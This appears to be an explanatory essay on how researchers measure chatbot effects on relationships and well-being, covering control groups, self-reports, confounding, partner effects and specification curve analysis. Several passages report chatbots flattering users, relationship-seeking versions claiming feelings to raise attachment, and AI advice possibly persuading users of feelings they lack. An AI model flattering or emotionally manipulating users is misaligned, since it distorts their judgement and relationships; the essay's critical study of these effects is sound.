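The satisfaction result comes from comparing users of an agreeable chatbot with users of a neutral one, with no group that went without a chatbot. The gap between the two groups therefore does not show whether users of the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their human interactions or users of the neutral one became more satisfied. Techno Sapiens reports that "those in the AI condition" felt less satisfied, which sounds as if the study had found that talking to any AI lowers satisfaction.

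The effect of using an agreeable chatbot at all is the sum of two differences:

agreeable − none = (agreeable − neutral) + (neutral − none)

In the trial, satisfaction was 0.19 points lower with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one. The effect of a neutral chatbot compared with no chatbot is unknown, and the trial is equally compatible with a gain or a loss. If a neutral chatbot raised satisfaction by 0.30 points, say by helping people think their problems through, users of the agreeable one would still be 0.11 points better off than people with no chatbot. If a neutral chatbot lowered satisfaction by 0.30 points, users of the agreeable one would be 0.49 points worse off, and removing the flattery would undo less than half of that loss.

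The no-AI group cannot supply the missing number for social satisfaction. The team asked about it in the surveys that accompanied the sessions and weeks, but the no-AI group took only the first and last surveys, so no comparison with the chatbot groups is possible and the paper reports none. The team did compare emotional well-being and found a "suggestive small positive effect" of using AI. That effect is hard to interpret because the chatbot groups spent twelve sessions putting their problems into words while the no-AI group had no task, and writing about a problem may help regardless of who or what replies. A stronger design would have asked the no-AI group to write about the same topics for the same length of time and to answer the same weekly questions.

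The nearest substitute is Zhao and colleagues' comparison of people using AI as usual with people mostly doing without it. They blocked AI websites in participants' browsers and checked their ChatGPT accounts for lapses. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for the whole period than in the group that gave it up for a day. Satisfaction with social interactions rose by 0.137 standard deviations more, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Those who abstained longer also met more people in person, and some described asking friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in time spent with others, but the findings are compatible because comparing two chatbots cannot detect a loss of contact that both cause.

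The deactivation trial has weaknesses that the three-week trial avoided. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Those who abstained for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6, which may be why 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers, but this works only if the information they had about the dropouts was enough to predict what those people would have said.

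Their trial also removed every use of AI at once. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Much of the human contact that came back may have been practical, such as asking a colleague about a spreadsheet or calling a parent for a recipe. Neither trial measured whether Hannah would be closer to Joel if she stopped asking a chatbot about their quarrels.

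## Three trials with different comparison groups

A passive control group only answers the surveys, as the no-AI group did in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. An active control group does something else for the same length of time, such as talking to another chatbot or playing a game. A comparison with a passive group measures the whole effect of taking part, while a comparison with an active group shows the effect of what differs between the two activities but misses any effect they share.

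In *Are LLM-based Chatbot Interventions Properly Controlled?*, a plan for a review of health chatbot trials, Druart, Faria and colleagues warn that researchers define control groups inconsistently and often match them poorly. For example, a highly engaging chatbot compared with minimal educational material might do better just because it is less boring. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin complains that people keep forgetting how much a chatbot's effect depends on the alternative, especially when research turns into headlines and policy.

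### One conversation about a problem or a hobby

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial with an active control group. In it, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The team randomly assigned about eight in nine of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest, roughly 250 people, to discuss a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

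In that survey, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The chatbot gave the hobby group advice anyway, at about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The gap of 16 percentage points compares advice about problems with advice about pastimes, so it does not measure how much the advice changed what people did. Suppose the chatbot tells Hannah to talk to Joel about money on a quiet evening, and she does. She can truthfully say she followed the advice, even if she would have talked to him anyway. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers would need a group with similar problems and no advice, and would have to ask both groups whether they had the talk. If 75 in 100 people had it after a chatbot suggested it, and 60 in 100 had it without any advice, the advice would have changed what 15 in 100 people did.

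The answers are also self-reports, and Luettgau and colleagues point out that people may misremember what they did or say what makes them look good. A "yes" can cover anything from sending a text message to leaving a job. The team tried to account for this by having a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. More than 60% of participants reported following even the highest-stakes advice. The team detected no link between a chatbot's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. In an unplanned analysis, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow the advice, but keen users may both draw out more flattery and act on more suggestions.

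The team measured well-being with a score that combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. One unit of the score is roughly one standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 lower in the advice group than in the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), which is compatible with no effect and makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

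The paper's abstract describes the first difference as a temporary drop in well-being after personal advice, but its discussion section describes it as a temporary rise after talking about hobbies. A difference of −0.09 between the groups fits both descriptions, and only a passive group could show how people would have felt without any conversation. The paper's full title states that the advice "does not improve their well-being", which in this design means that it did no more for people than a chat about hobbies. Well-being returned roughly to its starting level in both groups, so a lasting benefit from both kinds of conversation seems unlikely.

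The trial also provides little evidence about bad advice, because a second model checked every reply and replaced those it judged harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The outcome measure is too broad to pick up most changes in a relationship. Hannah and Joel could grow apart without much effect on a score that also covers her sleep and her job.

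### People who got worse and people who got better

Luettgau and colleagues also counted participants whose mental health declined. Between the first survey and the follow-up, about 6–8% of each group went from below to above the clinical threshold on a short depression or anxiety questionnaire, and a similar share worsened by at least two points. In the advice group, more than a hundred people crossed the threshold within three weeks of asking an AI for advice. Without a control group, readers could have mistaken this for an effect of the advice.

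But the rate was about the same among people who had talked about gardening or football. Some people have a bad fortnight whatever they do, and each questionnaire had only two questions, so a slightly gloomier answer could push someone over the threshold. At these rates, of a million people who asked a chatbot for advice today, at least 60,000 would cross the threshold within three weeks even if the advice had no effect, and some of them would blame the chatbot.

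The similar rates do not prove that the conversations were harmless. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so any harm from chatbots in general would appear in both. The hobby group was also small. If the true rate was 7% in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a harm to 2% of people.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more on the same well-being score than people who had not. The table shows the difference.

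| Topic of the conversation | Followers' extra improvement straight after the conversation | Followers' extra improvement two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| A personal problem | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| A hobby or interest | +0.13 | +0.17 |

People who followed advice about a hobby improved at least as much as those who followed advice about a personal problem, so the benefit did not depend on solving a personal problem. Without the hobby group, researchers might have concluded that good advice makes people happier. Part of the difference between people who followed the advice and those who didn't was there right after the conversation, before anyone could have acted on it. That part must reflect what kind of people they were or how the conversation had gone. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some participants were readier to change their lives, and so were more likely both to act and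 to feel better. Others may tend to give positive answers, including when asked whether they took the advice.

The difference in the advice group grew from 0.05 to 0.11 over the following weeks, which is harder to explain. Doing something new may lift people's mood, whether the suggestion is about a marriage or a choir. Reverse causation is also possible, because someone having a good fortnight has more energy to act on suggestions. The team could not tell these explanations apart because it did not assign people to follow the advice.

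The researchers did randomly assign how much the chatbot knew about the user. Giving it participants' backgrounds and survey answers raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05. The researchers can attribute these small differences to personalisation, but even the personalised advice was no better for well-being than talking about a hobby.

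### Heavy use that nobody assigned

Earlier in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial of 981 people, from which Shi and colleagues took their evidence on displacement. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

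The assigned groups did not differ consistently. For example, people given non-personal topics cut back less on socialising but did no better on the other three outcomes. Outcomes varied more clearly with time spent using ChatGPT. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, people who used it for longer each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier".

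This result is observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the personal topics, but participants chose how long to talk, so the randomisation doesn't make heavy users within a group similar to light users.

Suppose one group has 100 people and ChatGPT has no effect on any of them. Thirty have a bad month, perhaps because a partner moves out, and score 3 on a loneliness scale. The other 70 score 2. People having a bad month are more likely to spend their evenings talking to ChatGPT.

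| | Number of people | Number having a bad month | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 30 | 24 | 2.8 |
| Light users | 70 | 6 | 2.1 |

The heavy users are lonelier by 0.7 points, although ChatGPT had no effect on them. If the researchers instead compared randomly assigned groups, each group would contain about 30 people having a bad month and average about 2.3, so the researchers would correctly find no difference.

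Analysts can reduce the problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for someone who became lonely later, for example because their partner left in the second week. Loneliness and use could also each increase the other. Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, told MIT Media Lab that they did not want people to conclude that more use necessarily does harm.

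Researchers would have to assign usage levels to find out what heavy use does. They could limit half the participants to five minutes a day and ask the other half to use the AI for thirty, then compare the groups by assigned time, regardless of actual use. More data on self-chosen use, such as the nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions analysed in OpenAI's companion study, can make a correlation very precise but can't show what causes it.

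The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end than at the start, but both changes may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. People may sign up for a study when they feel lonelier than usual and later return to normal, and how much people socialise varies with the season. The participants who had non-personal conversations were an active control group, much like the hobby group in the British trial, so comparing them with those who had personal conversations shows only the effect of the personal content.

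*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the trial, concludes that the findings "do not substantiate claims of harmful effects". That seems right, but the findings do not show that heavy use is safe either, because a modest harm from heavy use would have produced the same correlation.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* reports a Google DeepMind trial devoted entirely to relationship advice. For five days in a row, participants talked to a chatbot for 15–20 minutes about a set topic, such as their personal boundaries or a difficult conversation they needed to have. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had no information about the user, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long survey about the user's life. The analysis included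 992 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session.

Personalisation made little difference to how close the three groups felt to the chatbot or how much they regretted sharing information. But the team had planned the trial to detect differences of d = 0.30 or more, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

The larger changes happened over time in all three groups. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the last. People also came to find the chatbot more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. The team attributes these changes to repeated exposure.

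This is a natural explanation for closeness to the chatbot, but other things changed too. Participants appear to have discussed the topics in a fixed order, from the ingredients of a healthy relationship on the first day to a past hurt on the fourth and a difficult conversation on the fifth. They also rated their conversations as increasingly intimate, as one would expect from this order even if familiarity with the chatbot played no part. Being asked the same questions every day may also have changed their answers.

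An untreated group would help because it goes through the same days and answers the same questions. Researchers can then subtract the change that happens anyway:

effect of exposure = (after − before, with the chatbot) − (after − before, without it)

The DeepMind trial provides only the first of these differences. All three groups had five conversations, so comparing them cancels out the effect of exposure. An untreated group could have rated its comfort with friends twice, five days apart, though not its closeness to a chatbot it had never used.

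### Did people become less willing to ask their friends?

Before and after the five days, the DeepMind team had participants rate how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert (such as a therapist) and a chatbot for advice on personal issues. The paper says that comfort with all three human sources fell, both among people whose chatbot knew nothing about them and among those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. If so, five days of AI advice might discourage people from turning to each other, which is the displacement that Shi and colleagues fear.

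The statistical model gives weaker support than this suggests. In simplified form, it predicts each person's final rating from the first one:

comfort afterwards = constant + 0.55 × comfort before + adjustment for the source of advice

Relative to the chatbot, the adjustment was −0.62 for friends, −0.66 for experts and −1.26 for acquaintances. These numbers compare people with the chatbot and do not measure a fall over time. Suppose that average comfort with friends stays at 5.5 out of 7 while comfort with the chatbot rises from 4.5 to 5.5. The model would then give friends an adjustment of −0.55, close to the reported figure, even though average comfort with friends had not fallen. The final ratings for friends and the chatbot would also be equal, so a negative adjustment does not show that people ended up preferring the chatbot.

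The wording of the question also changed. At the start, participants rated "an AI chatbot", with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and at the end they rated the chatbot they had used for the past five days. People who distrust chatbots in general may be comfortable with one they have just spent more than an hour talking to. That alone could raise the rating for AI, and so make the adjustments for people more negative.

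The randomised comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. People whose chatbot had their survey profile ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts for advice than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. For friends, the difference was 0.25 points, just short of statistical significance. The team suggests that a chatbot with survey data seems more like a machine and is therefore harder to mistake for a human adviser. They did not test this explanation, and they had originally planned to analyse each source of advice separately. Still, if another trial repeated the result, it would mean that a chatbot's design can affect whether its users also seek advice from people.

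### Longer trials with less exposure or none

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to having an untreated group. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final survey a month later. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of about twenty further conversations, after allowing for whatever else happened that month. The paper describes them as separate trials with participants from the same pool, so it is less certain that the groups were alike than if people had been randomly assigned between them.

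Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve users' emotional or social health. Within the daily trial, the team also randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for instance by claiming to have feelings. Users of the relationship-seeking versions found the chatbot less engaging as the weeks went by, but they still became more attached to it than users of the colder versions did.

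In the DeepMind trial, closeness to the chatbot rose over five days, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the sense that the chatbot understood the user fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. The measures and the chatbots differed, but the contrast is a reason not to extend a five-day trend to a year. Kirk's participants also found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so a study of only the first week would have overestimated their lasting appeal. Sadness at the end of a conversation did grow, but mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

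In a 2025 trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University, 183 people spent 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing a word game. The word game gave the control group a daily task on a screen without conversation, so the trial could reveal an effect of chatbots in general, which a comparison with the British hobby group could not. Guingrich and Graziano detected no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, and without adjusting for starting scores, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about d = 0.4 or larger, which is twice the difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found between their agreeable and neutral chatbots.

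## Measuring a relationship from both sides

In all these trials, only the user answered the questions. The other person in the relationship may have experienced the same weeks quite differently. A trial on couples' problems, published in *PLOS Mental Health* in September 2025, also collected answers only from the user.

### One partner and a chatbot named Amanda

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, instructed GPT-4o to behave like a relationship therapist, show empathy, ask one question at a time and give no advice for at least ten exchanges. They analysed data from 258 adults, mostly in the UK, who each had a partner and a specific problem they wanted to address. Of these, 130 had been randomly assigned to discuss the problem with the chatbot for 20–30 minutes, and 128 to spend about as long on a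 journaling task. The journaling group described a recent quarrel factually, then wrote about how a neutral outsider who wanted the best for everyone would see it, and how they could take that view themselves over the next two weeks. Everyone answered the same questionnaires before and after the session, and 240 answered them again two weeks later.

Thirteen of the 14 outcomes improved over time across the two groups, including relationship satisfaction, communication and well-being. The team had predicted that Amanda would do better than journaling, but the results did not support this. Satisfaction rose by 0.57 points with Amanda and 0.37 with journaling, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Judging by the published figures, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 standard deviations in favour of journaling to 0.2 in favour of Amanda. Only one outcome changed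 differently in the two groups. Right after the session, Amanda's users were less likely to report withdrawing when their partner raised a problem. This difference was no longer significant two weeks later, and one such result among 14 outcomes could easily be due to chance.

Vowels and colleagues conclude that both activities were effective, but without an untreated group they could not rule out that people would have improved anyway. Earlier evidence for the journaling task is favorable but doesn't settle the question. In *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time*, Finkel, Slotter and colleagues (2013) followed 120 married couples for two years and asked a random half of them to do a seven-minute version of the task three times in the second year. Marital quality held steady among those couples but kept falling among the rest. Both spouses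 took part, however, and Finkel and colleagues left open whether the task would work if only one did.

The task helped couples by preventing a decline in their happiness during the second year. They were no happier at the end of that year than at its start, so a before-and-after survey would have missed the benefit.

The Amanda trial's sample limits what the trial can show about harm. Of the 615 people who completed the screening survey, the team turned away 191 because they reported suicidal thoughts, violence or threats from a partner, or frequent emotional abuse, or named no specific problem. This protected people at risk, but it removed many of those for whom the quality of advice would matter most. The team also left out people who did not finish their conversation with Amanda, which could make the chatbot look better than it was if the conversation had annoyed them. The team did not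 survey partners, so every reported improvement in a couple's communication is one person's opinion.

The timing of the answers shows that such an opinion may have little to do with the partner. The largest immediate improvement was in how well participants thought they communicated with their partner about the problem (d = 0.45 across both groups). They gave this rating straight after the session, when few of them can have spoken to their partner, so their view of the communication changed before the communication itself could have improved.

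### What each measure can miss

Vowels and colleagues measured relationship satisfaction using a four-question version of the Couple Satisfaction Index, a validated scale. It covers one particular relationship, unlike the single item on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. Other scales measure closeness and conflict. Researchers can also count the hours a couple spends together or record whether they separate, but each of these measures can mislead in a different way.

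| Measure | Typical question, in paraphrase | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (Couple Satisfaction Index) | How satisfied are you with the relationship in general? | The user's standards can change while the relationship stays the same. |
| Closeness (Perceived Relationship Quality Components Inventory) | How intimate is your relationship? | One person can feel closer while the other feels crowded. |
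| Conflict and repair (Communication Patterns Questionnaire) | Do you both try to discuss a problem, or does one of you avoid it? | Quarrels may stop because one person has given up. |
| Time together | How many hours did you spend together this week? | An evening of arguing counts as much as an evening of fun. |
| Partner's report | The same questions, answered by the partner | A controlling partner may resent a change that is good for the user. |
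| Separation | Are you still together? | The answer does not show whether leaving was a mistake. |

Interviews with users suggest effects that these questions would not detect. Tseng and Liang interviewed 17 of their 25 participants about the limits of AI advice. Some worried that AI can "put words in users' mouths" and convince them that they feel more or less than they do. If Hannah is merely tired of quarrelling and a chatbot persuades her that she feels neglected, she may give a lower satisfaction score in good faith. The researcher could not tell from that score whether she had already felt neglected or the chatbot had convinced her that she did.

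Some of Wan and Hwang's interviewees suspected that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems, and a conflict scale would record the drop in conflict as an improvement. One woman wondered whether she was really herself when AI helped her communicate better, and whether people would accept her without it. A satisfaction scale would not measure this self-doubt or the skills other interviewees had learned, although either might matter more after a year than a small change in the score.

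About half of the interviewees saw little or no effect of AI on their relationships, yet most of them wanted to keep using it. Those who felt it had helped tended to use it less over time, so comparing heavy users with light users could make helpful advice look harmful.

### Effects on the user and on the partner

Researchers who study couples use the actor–partner model to separate two effects. The actor effect is the effect of a person's own behaviour on that person's outcome, and the partner effect is its effect on the other person's outcome. For chatbot advice, a simple version has one equation for each partner:

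Hannah's satisfaction = her starting level + a × (Hannah's chatbot use) + p × (Joel's chatbot use) + other influences

Joel's satisfaction = his starting level + a × (Joel's chatbot use) + p × (Hannah's chatbot use) + other influences

Here a is the actor effect and p is the partner effect. In a real couple, each could differ between Hannah and Joel, but in this invented example they are the same for both. Using a chatbot raises a person's own satisfaction by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, because it makes them feel understood and confident in their position. It lowers their partner's satisfaction by 0.6 points, because the partner has to argue with advice from a conversation they never saw.

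| Who consults a chatbot | Hannah's satisfaction | Joel's satisfaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Only Hannah | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Only Joel | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Both | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

When only Hannah consults a chatbot, a survey of users shows a benefit of 0.4 points but misses Joel's larger loss of 0.6. The outcome is worse in the last row, where both use one. Each is better off using a chatbot whatever the other does, but both end up less satisfied than if neither had. In a similar example from Tseng and Liang, partners each consulted their own AI until one announced, "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend".

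The partner's use can also distort the results of a survey without random assignment. If couples tend to take up chatbots together, comparing users with non-users mostly means comparing couples where both partners use one (the last row) with couples where neither does (the first). Users would score 0.2 points lower, which would make it look as if Hannah's own use lowers her satisfaction, when it actually raises it.

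To measure how one person's use affects both partners, researchers could randomly choose one partner in each couple to receive the chatbot and then survey both. To learn what happens when both use one, they would also need couples in which both partners receive it. Finkel and colleagues assigned whole couples to the writing task, so their result shows that the task helped but doesn't separate the actor effect (the benefit of one's own writing) from the partner effect (the benefit of a spouse's writing). The analysis must also account for partners' tendency to give similar answers. In a trial that assigns whole couples, 240 people in 120 couples provide less information than 240 strangers.

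### Getting the partner's account

Studies that include both partners are scarce. Most of the studies in a 2025 review, *Design Framework for Conversational Agent in Couple relationships*, gave the chatbot to one partner only. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied both, randomly assigning 36 couples to three versions of a chatbot that led them through personal questions together. Two versions made the couples open up more, but only the one that also prompted partners to support each other reliably increased closeness. Researchers can therefore randomise couples and measure both people, but this chatbot took part openly in a shared conversation, whereas Hannah consults hers alone.

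Evidence from people whose partners privately get advice from AI is mostly anecdotal. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, analysed 131 public posts, videos and articles, including 26 accounts by people whose partners had used AI to communicate with them. One woman discovered that ChatGPT had written every card from her husband and several months of his apologies. People who made such discoveries often felt deceived, and it changed what they thought of messages they had once welcomed. If researchers had surveyed one of these couples a week before the discovery, both partners might have said the relationship was going well. Only a study that lasts long enough for some partners to find out could measure this harm.

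One wife was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but she decided that it meant he cared, and it led to some difficult conversations. Negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones, though Wang and Luppi had searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which people with a grievance are more likely to write. Most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees, by contrast, saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One was moved almost to tears when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. But these interviewees all used AI for the same purpose themselves, so they had reason to be lenient. Reactions may also depend on whether the person asked AI for advice, as this mother did, or had it write an apology.

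Inviting partners into a study may reveal that the user consults a chatbot, and that disclosure could change the relationship the researchers want to measure. Inviting partners also narrows the sample. *ASIDE* (2026), a study of ten couples using an AI tool that helps them look back on a conflict, required both partners to consent separately and let either end the session for both. These rules are ethically sound, but couples who can agree to discuss an old quarrel in front of researchers probably get on better than couples who can't. If researchers obtain both partners' consent before assigning anyone to a group, refusals cannot make the groups differ, though the results would still apply only to couples willing to take part.

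### When a break-up is a good outcome

Couples who separate during a study have no relationship to rate at follow-up, and a study that drops them can report an improvement that never happened. Suppose 90 couples rate their relationship at 5.5 and ten rate theirs at 2.5, for an average of 5.2. If the ten unhappy couples separate and are dropped, the average rises to 5.5 even though the other 90 ratings haven't changed.

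Researchers shouldn't count every separation as a harm, and one partner's account is seldom enough to tell whether it was one. Lauren, a 32-year-old interviewed by the magazine Dazed, said that ChatGPT offered to write a break-up letter whenever she mentioned doubts about her boyfriend. She and her boyfriend were also fighting every weekend. In Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI*, a woman named Claire suspects that her former partner's decision to leave wasn't really his own. She thinks ChatGPT made the relationship look worse than it was because he told it only the bad things, but he might say that it helped him admit he was unhappy.

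To judge whether someone was right to leave a relationship, researchers need to know whether the person was safe before leaving and whether they are safe now. They could ask about fear, threats, injuries and control over money, and keep asking after the separation, because violence does not always end with the relationship. Regret is also worth measuring, but not in the first weeks, when even people who were right to leave may miss their partner. Regret is weaker evidence than safety, since people tend to defend decisions they cannot undo. Researchers should also measure both people's later well-being and report it separately for each. If Hannah left because Joel frightened her, his unhappiness afterwards does not show that the advice was bad.

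Even with all these answers, the fair comparison is between everyone in each group, whether or not they separated. Suppose 14 of 100 people with a chatbot leave their partners within a year, compared with 8 of 100 without one. The 14 may differ from the 8, perhaps because their problems were milder, so differences in their later well-being may have nothing to do with the advice. If fewer people in the whole chatbot group live in fear at the end of the year and average well-being is no lower, the additional break-ups probably did more good than harm. If just as many live in fear and average well-being is lower, the advice probably ended some relationships that were worth keeping.

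## One set of surveys, thousands of possible analyses

A survey of couples might ask about satisfaction, closeness, conflict and time together, and a team that finds no effect on satisfaction can test the other three. The team also has to decide how to count chatbot use, whom to include and which confounders to adjust for. This freedom, called analytic flexibility, allows honest researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same answers, and allows anyone to keep trying analyses until a result is statistically significant. Orben and Przybylski tried to address this problem in their 2019 paper on teenagers and technology, which started a dispute about which analyses such an attempt should include.

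### Counting the analyses

Orben and Przybylski used three large surveys, two American and one British, with a total of 355,358 adolescents. *Improving Transparency*, Orben's thesis chapter based on their paper, explains why such surveys produce conflicting findings. The surveys contain many loosely defined questions, so each researcher must decide which ones count as well-being. One of the American surveys, Monitoring the Future, has 13 usable questions about depression, happiness and self-esteem, and earlier papers had combined them in different ways. The surveys are also so large that even tiny correlations can be statistically significant, such as a correlation of 0.007 with 78,000 respondents.

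The other American survey, the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, offers the fewest choices. Researchers can combine its five questions about sadness and suicide in 31 ways and score each combination in two ways. They can measure technology use by time on electronic devices, time watching television, or the average of the two. Finally, they can include controls, the variables an analysis adjusts for, or leave them out:

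31 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 372 analyses

Monitoring the Future allows 40,966 analyses, counted the same way. The British Millennium Cohort Study allows 603,979,752, because it has 49 well-being questions, 24 for the teenagers and 25 for their caregivers. Orben and Przybylski ran all the analyses they had listed for the American surveys and 20,004 of the British ones. The British analyses covered each question on its own, the scales that earlier researchers had used, and a random sample of other combinations.

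### From a list of choices to a curve

The method is called specification curve analysis, and it means running every defensible version of an analysis and reporting all the results together. A specification is one complete set of choices, such as "television, all five questions averaged, no controls". For each one, Orben and Przybylski fitted a regression:

well-being = constant + β × technology use + controls (if any) + other influences

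They expressed both main variables in standard deviations, so a β of −0.05 means that a teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average tends to score 0.05 standard deviations lower on well-being. They then sorted the estimates from most negative to most positive and plotted them as a curve, with marks underneath showing which analytical choices produced each estimate. They summarized the curve by its median.

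A curve can lie mostly below zero by chance, because every analysis reuses the same teenagers. If the sample happens to include some unusually gloomy heavy users, thousands of analyses will tend to give negative results. Orben and Przybylski therefore compared the real curve with curves from data altered to contain no association. They subtracted β × technology use from each teenager's well-being score, which removes the association and leaves everything else in place. They then drew a new sample of teenagers at random from the altered data, allowing repeats, and recalculated the whole curve. They did this 500 times for each survey, and none of the artificial curves had a median as far from zero as the real one.

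The test can also fail to support a published claim. Orben describes how the method's inventors applied it to a paper claiming that hurricanes with female names kill more people. They ran 1,728 specifications. Most pointed in the same direction as the original claim, but few were statistically significant, and the curve as a whole did not differ significantly from curves made from data with no such link.

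For teenagers, then, a negative association exists in all three surveys. Its size depends heavily on the choices.

| Survey | Analyses included | Median β |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey | All | −0.035 |
| | Electronic devices only | −0.071 |
| | Television only | −0.012 |
| Monitoring the Future | All | −0.005 |
| | Social media only | −0.031 |
| | Weekend television only | +0.008 |
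| Millennium Cohort Study | All | −0.032 |
| | Social media only | −0.056 |
| | Teenagers' own answers | −0.046 |
| | Caregivers' answers | about 0 |
| | Without controls | −0.068 |
| | With controls | −0.005 |

Orben and Przybylski's figure of at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which they thought too small to justify a change of policy, is the median for the British survey. It is the highest of the three medians, not a ceiling on every analysis. For social media alone, the British median was 0.9%. (Whether a figure of this size is small in practice is a separate question.)

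The association shrinks from −0.068 to −0.005 when controls are added, the largest drop in the table. The controls may account for most of the association. But Orben and Przybylski also left out every teenager with a missing answer, so the typical British analysis fell from 11,018 people without controls to 6,566 with them. Some of the change could come from losing those teenagers, who may differ from the rest.

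### The critics' version

Orben began the project after criticising a 2017 paper by the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues that linked screen time to depression in the two American surveys. When she placed their choices on her curve for Monitoring the Future, their social media estimate fell at the 12th percentile, so most of the alternative analyses would have given a less negative result.

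Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) made the same accusation in return in *Underestimating digital media harm*, published in the same journal as the 2019 paper it disputed. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, later summed up their complaint as six choices that together reduced a substantial correlation to nearly zero. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) raised similar objections to another of Orben and Przybylski's papers, which used time diaries. They pointed out that twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed, and that a straight-line correlation can hide such a pattern.

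Orben and Przybylski replied to the first commentary in the same issue. They ran new analyses of Monitoring the Future and the British survey and published the code. They cited a statistical warning about the drawbacks of splitting continuous measures into categories, as happens when heavy users are compared with light users. They also plotted technology use beside listening to music. In the original analysis, music had a median β of −0.182 in Monitoring the Future, about thirty times that of technology, yet few people would conclude that music makes teenagers miserable. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring causes from these associations, but it doesn't address the complaint that the analysis mixed harmless screen use with harmful.

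In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and colleagues re-ran the specification curves on the same three surveys. They reproduced the original results with the original settings, so a coding error does not explain the dispute. They then analyzed each activity separately, instead of combining social media with television, and analyzed girls and boys separately. They gave each well-being scale equal weight so that a scale with many parts could not dominate. They also removed controls that might themselves be consequences of social media use. After these changes, the median β for social media among girls was between −0.11 and −0.24. They reported that this association was stronger than those between mental health and binge drinking, obesity or hard drug use.

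Orben and Przybylski's own results partly support the first change. Haidt writes in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* that the 2019 figures for social media alone were several times larger than the headline figures. That is true of Monitoring the Future, where the median goes from −0.005 to −0.031, but in the British survey the median less than doubles. Orben and Przybylski's work also supports separating girls and boys. In *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (2019), they and Dienlin found that only 16% of their significant models came from data on boys.

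The median depends on how many analyses use each scale. About half of the 20,004 British analyses used the caregivers' answers, which had almost no association with technology use. If Orben and Przybylski had run twice as many analyses of the teenagers' answers, the median would have moved towards −0.046, even with the same data.

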